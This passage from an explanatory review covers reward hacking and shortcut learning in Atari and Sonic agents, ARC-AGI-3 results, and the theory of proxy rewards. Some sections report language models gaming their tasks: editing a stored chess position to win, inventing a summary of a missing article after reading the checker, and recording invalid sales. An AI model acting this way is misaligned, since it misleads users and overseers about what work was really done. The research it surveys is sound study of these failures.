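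The researchers call this goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun. That label fits if the agent's goal was to stay level with the opponent's paddle. It seems more natural to say that the agent was trying to hit the ball but had a poor way of locating it.

### Agents with removable cues

The readable agents are called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage that all information must pass through in a form people can understand. A SCoBot's first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, using a fixed set of functions. The last stage chooses an action from these numbers alone.

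Delfosse and colleagues train a small neural network to do this last step, then convert it into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In Skiing, for example, one agent steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

If a person deletes an object from the list, the agent can't use it. The researchers deleted the opponent's paddle and trained new agents, which could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. These agents won by hitting steep shots that the opponent was too slow to reach, so they didn't need to know where it was.

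Pong agents also improved with a different remedy, an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The reward helped beginner agents, which hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

In the following scores, "guided" means that a person removed information that seemed unimportant and, in some games, added a reward.

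| Game | Deep network | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

In Pong, removing the opponent did not hurt the agents' performance. Guidance can also do harm. In Boxing, the researchers removed information including the objects' previous positions and speeds, and the score fell from 97.1 to 69.0, perhaps because it helps to know which way the other boxer is moving.

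In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but the agents earned more by punching monkeys on the bottom floor. The fault was in the reward, so removing a cue would not have fixed it. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level.

The researchers needed two attempts to design the extra reward for Skiing. The first version depended on the skier's distance from the next pair of flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The researchers then added a reward for speed. An agent with a readable decision tree can evidently exploit a badly chosen reward as well as any other agent, although the tree may make the cause easier to find.

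The table makes the comparison with deep networks look more favourable than it is. All these agents trained for only 20 million frames, on a recent version of the Atari software that uses sticky actions. On an older version, the same kind of deep network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo, compared with 790 on the recent one.

SCoBots also had an easier task because they got an almost error-free list of objects from the console's memory. When the researchers simulated a detector that missed 5 percent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, the neural-network version learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The lists still leave out some things that matter, such as the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man.

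### Changing games through their memory

The code of the Atari games is not publicly available, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting the console's working memory during play. Finding the right memory locations takes some investigation. For example, Pong stores the opponent's position in two places, and overwriting one of them has no effect because the game restores it at the next step. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. Some change colours or the way objects move, others remove dangers so that an agent can practise one skill at a time, and a few change the reward.

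In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues compared PPO agents with small groups of people, sometimes only three per game. Both had practised on the original games. The table also includes agents trained on the changed game from the start.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
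| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Kangaroo differs from the other four games because even the agents trained without enemies scored nothing. With no monkeys to punch, an agent has to climb to earn points. The zero scores probably mean that the agents never learned to climb, as in Montezuma's Revenge, so they are not good evidence of a shortcut.

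### Simpler games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test using a larger version of HackAtari with more than 224 variations. Earlier studies had often made games harder, so agents might have failed only because of the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues wanted variations in which people would do at least as well as before. For instance, they stopped the traffic in Freeway, and in Frostbite they lined up the drifting ice blocks and held them still.

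The tests covered 17 games, with one to four variations each, for a total of 30 or 32 (the paper gives both numbers). The algorithms included DQN, its descendants C51 and i-DQN, PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Several other agents, including SCoBots, worked with objects instead of raw pixels. Every type did significantly worse on the variations. SCoBots lost the least, about 20 percent overall, and IMPALA stayed above the level of expert human players on average.

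To compare the agents with people, the researchers picked one variation of each of 15 games and recruited 128 or 134 participants (again the paper gives both numbers). Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, 11 of them by a lot. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents lost even more.

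Object-based agents were insensitive to colour changes, as expected. SCoBots lost less than 30 percent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops for all the object-based agents.

This is good evidence that the agents are brittle, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the drops are probably larger than they would be for a random selection. People also always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of their improvement may have come from learning the game. Fatigue would have lowered their scores, and the researchers suggest it as one reason people did worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

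The measure also compares each player only with their own earlier performance, after adjusting for what random play would score. For the Pong scores in the 2024 paper, it gives a drop of about 80 percent for the agent and a rise of about 13 percent for people. Yet they scored nearly the same on the altered game, −12.6 for the agent and −12.2 for people. The percentages differ so much because people had been much worse at ordinary Pong. Blüml and colleagues caution that their measure does not show which player is better.

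The researchers conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts, but a lower score on an easier game shows only that the agent's policy depended on something they changed. It doesn't identify what. In one variation of Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice. An agent that fails there may not have learned a false rule like "follow the opponent". Its network may just respond unpredictably to images slightly different from those in training.

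IMPALA differed from the other deep agents in both its algorithm and its larger network, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its relative success. The title's claim about "human intelligence" is narrower than it sounds, because the paper defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

### The clock in Sonic the Hedgehog

The Pong agent watched an object that plays a part in the game, but agents trained on Sonic the Hedgehog appear to have used the timer and scoreboard, which only record what has happened. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving Sonic to the right, and tested them on 11 new levels.

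The timer is useful to an agent because the game is predictable. If the agent always takes the same route through a level, Sonic reaches a given pit at the same moment every time, so the agent can learn to jump when the timer shows 12 seconds without recognising the pit. That timing fails in a new level, where the pit is somewhere else. Clouds and other parts of the background may mislead the agent in the same way, since they move backwards as Sonic moves forwards.

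The researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the reward at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. They also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard and measured their reward on the new levels.

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN, the smaller network | 1,052 | 1,141 |
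| IMPALA, the larger network | 1,130 | 1,250 |

Covering the scoreboard raised the reward by 8 percent for the smaller network and 11 percent for the larger one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the difference is probably real, but it is small. Even the better agents earned far less on the new levels than in training, so the scoreboard can explain only a small part of their failure.

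### Why training doesn't remove a false cue

Song and colleagues describe the problem mathematically by dividing what the agent sees in state s into two parts:

observation = h(f(s), g(s))

The function f produces the elements that have the same meaning in every level, such as Sonic and his enemies. The function g produces the elements that vary between levels, such as the background, and h combines the two sets into one image.

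In a simple numerical example, suppose the right action is 2s, and in the only training level both parts of the observation equal s. The agent gives the useful part a weight of α and the other part a weight of 1 − α, so its action is

2αs + 2(1 − α)s = 2s

The agent therefore acts perfectly whatever α is, and nothing in training favours one value over another. Suppose the second part equals −s in a new level. The action becomes (4α − 2)s, which is still right if α = 1. If α = 0.5, the agent does nothing, and if α = 0, it does the opposite of what it should.

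Song and colleagues prove that standard training from random starting weights can't remove the dependence on the second part in a one-step linear problem of this kind. In their experiments on longer problems, the loss on new levels grew with the amount of irrelevant information. Adding layers to the network reduced this loss, even though extra layers don't give a purely linear network any new policies. This gives some reason to hope that larger networks rely less on false cues, but they may still use a cue that is perfectly reliable in training.

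Ordinary Pong is like having only one training level, because the opponent always follows the ball.

### What saliency maps can show

Song and colleagues first noticed the timer on saliency maps. Like the occlusion maps of the Seaquest reward model, these highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that such maps are easy to misread.

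"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims went beyond describing what the map highlighted and offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations on their own agents, using copies of Breakout and the maze game Amidar in which they could change the game state. In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The map lit up at the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent was aiming there. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the map for shifts in one direction and brighter for shifts in the other, so its brightness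 depended on where it was on the screen. In Amidar, enemies seemed to light up more when they were close to the player, but the researchers found no meaningful connection between brightness and distance.

The Amidar agent's maps also highlighted the score, often as strongly as the player's own figure. During play, the researchers held the displayed score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's total reward changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, so it did depend on the display. The resets and random numbers did the most damage. But the maps looked much the same whichever change the researchers made, so they could not have been used to predict which changes would hurt the agent.

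The maps for Pong were misleading because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the agent seem to be following the game sensibly. The evidence for the shortcut comes from the decision tree and from changing the opponent, and the retrained agents show that the cue was unnecessary. The 2025 results also come from changing the games, but most of these changes don't reveal which cue an agent used.

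In Sonic, only saliency maps suggest that agents used the clouds. Two experiments tested the scoreboard, but neither directly measures how much an ordinary agent relied on it. Training on the scoreboard alone shows that it contains enough information to do well, and covering it shows that agents learn slightly better habits without it. A more direct test would be to change the clock while an ordinary agent is playing, as Atrey and colleagues did with the score in Amidar.

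### Whether a reliable cue is a mistake

As with CoastRunners, one could argue that the Pong agent did nothing wrong. Its task was to beat one particular program, whose paddle follows the ball as reliably as the ball bounces off the walls. If the ball flickers and the paddle doesn't, watching the paddle may even be sensible. Removing the cue barely changed the score, so by the standard of ordinary Pong the agent had no error to correct.

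This defence works less well for Sonic. The researchers set aside 11 levels because they wanted agents that could play new ones, and relying on the scoreboard seems to have made that harder. The agent could not have learned this from its training levels, but it still did worse at the task the researchers cared about.

In Pong, the mistake was mainly in what people inferred from the score. Blüml and colleagues point out that DQN's developers wanted agents to apply past experience to new situations, and a high score in an unchanged game is poor evidence of that. They recommend testing agents on variations kept out of training. They acknowledge that developers may eventually tune their agents to the published variations, which would make those tests less informative.

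People can also learn habits that fail when a game changes. Blüml and colleagues suggest that some participants did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze because they had learned a safe route through the old one. A Pong agent that will only ever face the built-in opponent can keep tracking that opponent's paddle, but one meant to play against people will have to track the ball.

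## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

The agent that followed the opponent's paddle learned about Pong only from pixels and points. A large language model has been trained on text about Pong, and about keys, doors and coins, before it plays anything. Despite this background, it could still fail in two ways. It may not work out what the objects in an unfamiliar game do, or it may understand the game and win in a way that nobody wanted. Researchers have tested the first failure mostly with puzzle games, and the second mostly with office tasks and programming.

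### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. It is told only that it is playing a game and has to win. It has to infer everything else, which according to *VISTA* (2026) includes the roles of objects, the rules, hidden states and possible goals.

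ARC-AGI-3's designers banned numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". This removed most of the cues that had helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether an agent can discover the role of an object it has no name for, rather than whether it helps to know what a key is for.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each completed level it is

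level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

up to a cap slightly above 100 percent, where "human actions" is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If people need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, it gets 25 percent. If it needs 100, it gets 4 percent, and at that point the test stops. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an agent that finishes the first two levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 5 percent for the game. A very low score can therefore hide a few successes.

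The claim that humans can solve all of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level on their first attempt, which the foundation required before accepting a game. Many people did not finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of the public games that the average tester scored 48 percent.

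### What the agents took the objects for

In the game cd82, the player must turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to recreate a target shown at the top left. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never connected these observations and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It.

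These examples come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 replays together with the models' written reasoning. In the most common failure, which Opus 4.7 showed in cd82, a model saw what an action did but not what it was for. The models also repeatedly mistook the games for ones from their training data, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated a game involving key combinations as Breakout. Its knowledge from text hurt its play because it spent its actions testing the rules of a different game.

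In another game, Opus 4.7 found the right method, rotating a shape and then placing it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap and treated changes in the top row of the screen as a sign of progress. It was pursuing a proxy for success that it had made up, not one that came from a reward function.

An early success could also make a wrong idea harder to abandon. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. The model decided it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

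ARC Prize had coding agents compare each replay with a written solution, and a person then checked the findings. ARC Prize did not report how many failures of each kind it found. GPT-5.5 returned no explanations in the official test, so the researchers got them from separate runs in which they asked it to describe its thinking. What a model writes about a game may not be what determined its moves. But the same wrong moves appear in the replays, so it is fairly safe to say that these models misread the games.

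### From half a percent to nearly all

Scores rose very quickly within six months. The following are for the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation does not publish.

| Model | Harness | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
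| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, according to the paper's April revision. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the Opus 5 result from 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports both Astra results, which are from September.

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, it controls the model's context and memory, provides tools and can let the model carry out several actions at once. The Standard harness is deliberately simple. After each action, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the reply, in which the model can leave notes for itself. When the record of the game exceeds 175,000 characters, it drops the oldest part. The Provider Adapter keeps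 the model's reasoning between turns and summarises old material instead of dropping it.

OpenAI had argued in July that this loss of memory explained much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor showing, because the model had to work out the game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI turned on both memory features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. In one game described in OpenAI's post, whose leaderboard link leads to cd82, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the memory features on. ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

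Both sides have a point, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Opus 5's 30.16 should be compared with the Standard figure of 62.7. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. But 99.9 percent is probably the more informative figure for judging whether a language model can grasp an unfamiliar game, since a test of a person's understanding wouldn't erase their thoughts after every move.

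The scores by reasoning effort support the same conclusion. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent at "none" and only 17.5 percent at "low". The Standard harness score may be higher at "none" because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness preserves. ARC Prize does not discuss this.

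Even the Standard scores are not fully comparable over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* introduced a prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward, but did not retest six earlier models because of the cost. Given how much memory mattered later, the earliest scores might have been somewhat higher with the new prompt.

A custom harness that Duke University researchers built with three of the public games in mind raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a different game. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses contain human insight into particular games, and that models had no trouble perceiving the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the second conclusion. It rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and people no longer solved them in fewer steps than the models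 did. This suggests that part of the original difficulty was visual or spatial, although the rewritten games were only rough equivalents.

Newer models also seem to have represented the games differently. ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.8 read them as "objects & systems, not pictures", and according to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated them into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Astra developed its own shorthand, which it used in one game to note the turn, its character's coordinates, and that the character was carrying nothing and facing west. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

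Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This seems a weak objection to the ARC-AGI-3 result, because ARC Prize describes the two harnesses as differing in memory. ARC Prize itself gives a better reason for caution, which is that the games are deterministic and each has a fixed goal that an agent can discover. An agent that does well at them has shown it can learn what unfamiliar objects do, at least in games of that kind.

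### Understanding a task and keeping to it

ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about whether an agent will keep to its task, because the designers want the agent to win the game and the models never see their score. The cap on level scores also limits the benefit of any exploit. Without it, an agent that found a two-action trick in a level where people need 20 actions would earn 100 times the normal credit. In a separate test where Astra could write and run programs, ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the isolated computer, but the test was not designed to tempt it to do so.

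Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, ran such a test with chess in 2025. It asked language models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they act, altered the stored position instead of outplaying their opponent. Critics objected that the prompts invited this, since they asked the model to win and gave it the means to cheat. The researchers replied that they had used realistic instructions and avoided pushing the models towards cheating, and that some older models cheated only after being told that normal play would not work.

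The objection has some force, because "win" doesn't fully describe what people want from a game of chess. But most requests are incomplete in the same way. A person asked to beat a chess program would usually understand that editing the board doesn't count, and a language model has read enough about chess to know this too. The experiment is therefore evidence that models don't always act on such knowledge, but one unusual game is not enough to establish how common the problem is.

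### Eight tasks with a loophole

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe the chess test as a single toy setting. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they looked for the behaviour in a wider range of tasks, using eight settings. None of these is a game, but each has a scoring rule that a model can satisfy without doing what the user wants.

| Setting | What counts as specification gaming |
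|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link for rating the service more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a different Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
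| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
| Programming, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | Picking a misaligned action that is said to earn high reward |

The data-entry setting resembles the NetHack task in which an agent could hallucinate the Oracle. The model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, and the user will later run a program that checks only that each task has an answer in the right format. One task file is empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, and then wrote a summary of the nonexistent article in the required format.

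The leading models tested, all from 2025, each exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. The average rates across models were highest in the easy programming problems, the sales task and the multiple-choice questions with a revealed score.

Whether all of these count as failures is debatable. If someone tells a model that the grader will give most points for answer C, the model might reasonably take this as a hint about which answer is wanted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but note that in most of them at least one model rarely exploited the reward. The settings are also staged, and models occasionally wrote that they might be in a test. Dharna and colleagues mostly exclude highly staged demonstrations from their collection because they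 wanted cases where the behaviour emerged while researchers were studying something else.

### What training to reason adds

Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a model and a version of it given further training of this kind. The further-trained version gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent. An increase of 170 percent would take a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the programming-type tasks and by 43 percent in the others.

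Comparing a model with its own earlier version is a good way to isolate the effect of training, but the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress in complicated tasks to exploit them. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater skill, as with the NetHack agents that had to learn to survive before they could cheat. In the OLMo pair, which showed the smallest increase, the earlier model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

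RL reasoning training amplified an existing tendency toward specification gaming. Even in the pair with the largest increase, the earlier model gamed its tasks at 37 percent of the later model's rate. These figures support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that specification gaming is a fundamental challenge "arising from RL reasoning training".

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed their tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models also often gamed their tasks with no reasoning, so the tendency cannot depend entirely on working out a plan to cheat.

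### An objective given partly in words

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which was guided only by its score, a language model also receives a request in words, so designers can tell it not to use a loophole. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this, gaming fell to almost zero in the sales task but only slightly in the programming tasks. They caution that their instructions named the exact exploit, which real designers often won't know in advance.

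They also told the models what to do if a task was impossible. In the data-entry setting, where the models could now skip the missing task, the rate fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for all the others. The models may therefore have made up some answers more because the user seemed to require one than to pass the check. Permission to give up worked less well in the programming tasks.

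Another difference is that the boat exploited its reward during training, while a language model making up a summary for a user receives no reward and its network does not change. The habit must therefore come from earlier training. If that training rewarded cheating on flawed problems, the model is repeating an exploit it learned from a faulty reward. If training rewarded only honest solutions, the case is closer to CoinRun, where an agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right because the companies do not release the training problems of their leading models.

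Correcting the reward function before release, as the NetHack researchers did with the Oracle check, is no longer enough. In the data-entry task, the faulty check belongs to the user, so the model's developer would never have seen it.

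## What theory says about proxy objectives and learned goals

A language model that summarises a missing article and a NetHack agent that hallucinates the Oracle have both passed faulty checks, and in both cases one could write a better check. Theorists have asked whether any proxy reward can be good enough to optimise safely. They compare the proxy with a "true reward", a number that represents the intended goal and that the agent never receives. There is a separate dispute about what the trained agent is aiming for, if anything.

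### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the second. In a given environment and for a given set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

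J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the invented CoastRunners example, J₁ is the game's points, and J₂ is 1 for an immediate finish and 0 for never finishing. In the long episode, racing earns 2,000 points and circling earns 15,000. Switching from racing to circling raises J₁ but lowers J₂ from 1 to 0, so the pair is hackable. If the boat could only race or stay at the starting line, racing would score higher on both rewards, and the pair would be unhackable.

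Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

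But the first proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans only the attic, and does so half the time. Its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. If it instead always cleans just the kitchen, it gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and then stick to one of two policies. If both rewards are rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, a third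 policy might get 0.6 from the proxy and 0.4 from the true reward. An agent that follows the best or the worst policy with equal probability averages 0.5 under both rewards, so the third policy is better than this mixture under the proxy but worse under the true reward. Such conflicts are absent only if every policy has the same rescaled score under both rewards.

The proxy and the true reward can still conflict when we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. One can still adjust these policies slightly in every direction, and some adjustment will raise one return and lower the other. A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a conflict need not arise. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has a useful unhackable proxy that is not just the true reward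 in another form. Such a proxy might give two policies the same return when one has a higher true return.

Potential-based shaping is consistent with the theorem, since it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Almost every other proxy is hackable, which makes the result less informative than it sounds. A proxy and a true reward count as a hackable pair even if they disagree only about policies that no training run would reach, or about a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive result by narrowing the set to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for a repaired proxy.

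### More capable agents

A proxy reward that differs from the true reward does harm only if the agent learns behavior on which the two disagree. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents are more likely to learn such behavior. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID epidemic, a simulated patient with diabetes, and River Raid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, and the largest had at least 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

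Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten commutes, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. Because most cars were already on the highway, the average speed rose, but the average commute got longer.

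Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. When more virus testing gave the epidemic agent better information, its true reward, which included the political downsides of restrictions, fell slightly.

The River Raid results were milder. For one proxy, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so this proxy worked. Some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. With another proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, but larger networks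 did not lower it.

The figure of five out of nine depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so the larger networks counted as "misaligned" because they gave more insulin and kept the patient safer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. The traffic result is more convincing, since few people would defend leaving a car on the ramp.

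Sudden drops are hard to test for because small agents' behaviour gives little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks.

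### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For a proxy reward, it predicts that training will first raise the true return and later lower it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains this with geometry.

Each policy takes each action a in each state s with a certain frequency, η(s, a), with later visits counted for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The expected return is

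J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × η(s, a)

Because this formula is linear, a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space, and training moves the policy as far as it can in that direction. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards differ, once the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies are removed from each reward.

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the proxy points straight up and the true reward points 60 degrees to the right of it. Moving up by one unit raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by 0.5. Suppose the policy then reaches a face of the solid that slopes up and to the left. Sliding one unit along this face raises the proxy return by 0.6 but lowers the true return by about 0.4. If the true reward were only 20 degrees from the proxy, the same slide would raise the true return by about 0.3.

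So the damage occurs when training reaches a limit on what the agent can do and has to turn. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction, which is 1 in the example. With θ at 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87, so training stops at the face, where the gain drops to 0.6. With θ at 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, so training continues.

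The tests used small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, with randomly generated rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall.

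The 19.3 percent figure is not an estimate for real games, because their designers don't draw rewards at random. It also excludes proxies that mislead an agent from the start. A more serious limitation is that the stopping rule requires someone to know how far the proxy can be from the true reward. If the actual angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. To use the rule, OpenAI would have had to know that points for targets were a poor measure of racing, and a designer who knows that would probably change the reward.

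### When a correlated proxy is safe

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with their goal in ordinary behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that this correlation does not show that the proxy is safe to maximise, though it adds that not every proxy becomes harmful.

A learned reward can correlate almost perfectly with the true reward and still lead an agent to behave badly. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward was wrong only in the intermediate state, and it kept the agent there. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.9982 over the states visited by the policy that always moves on.

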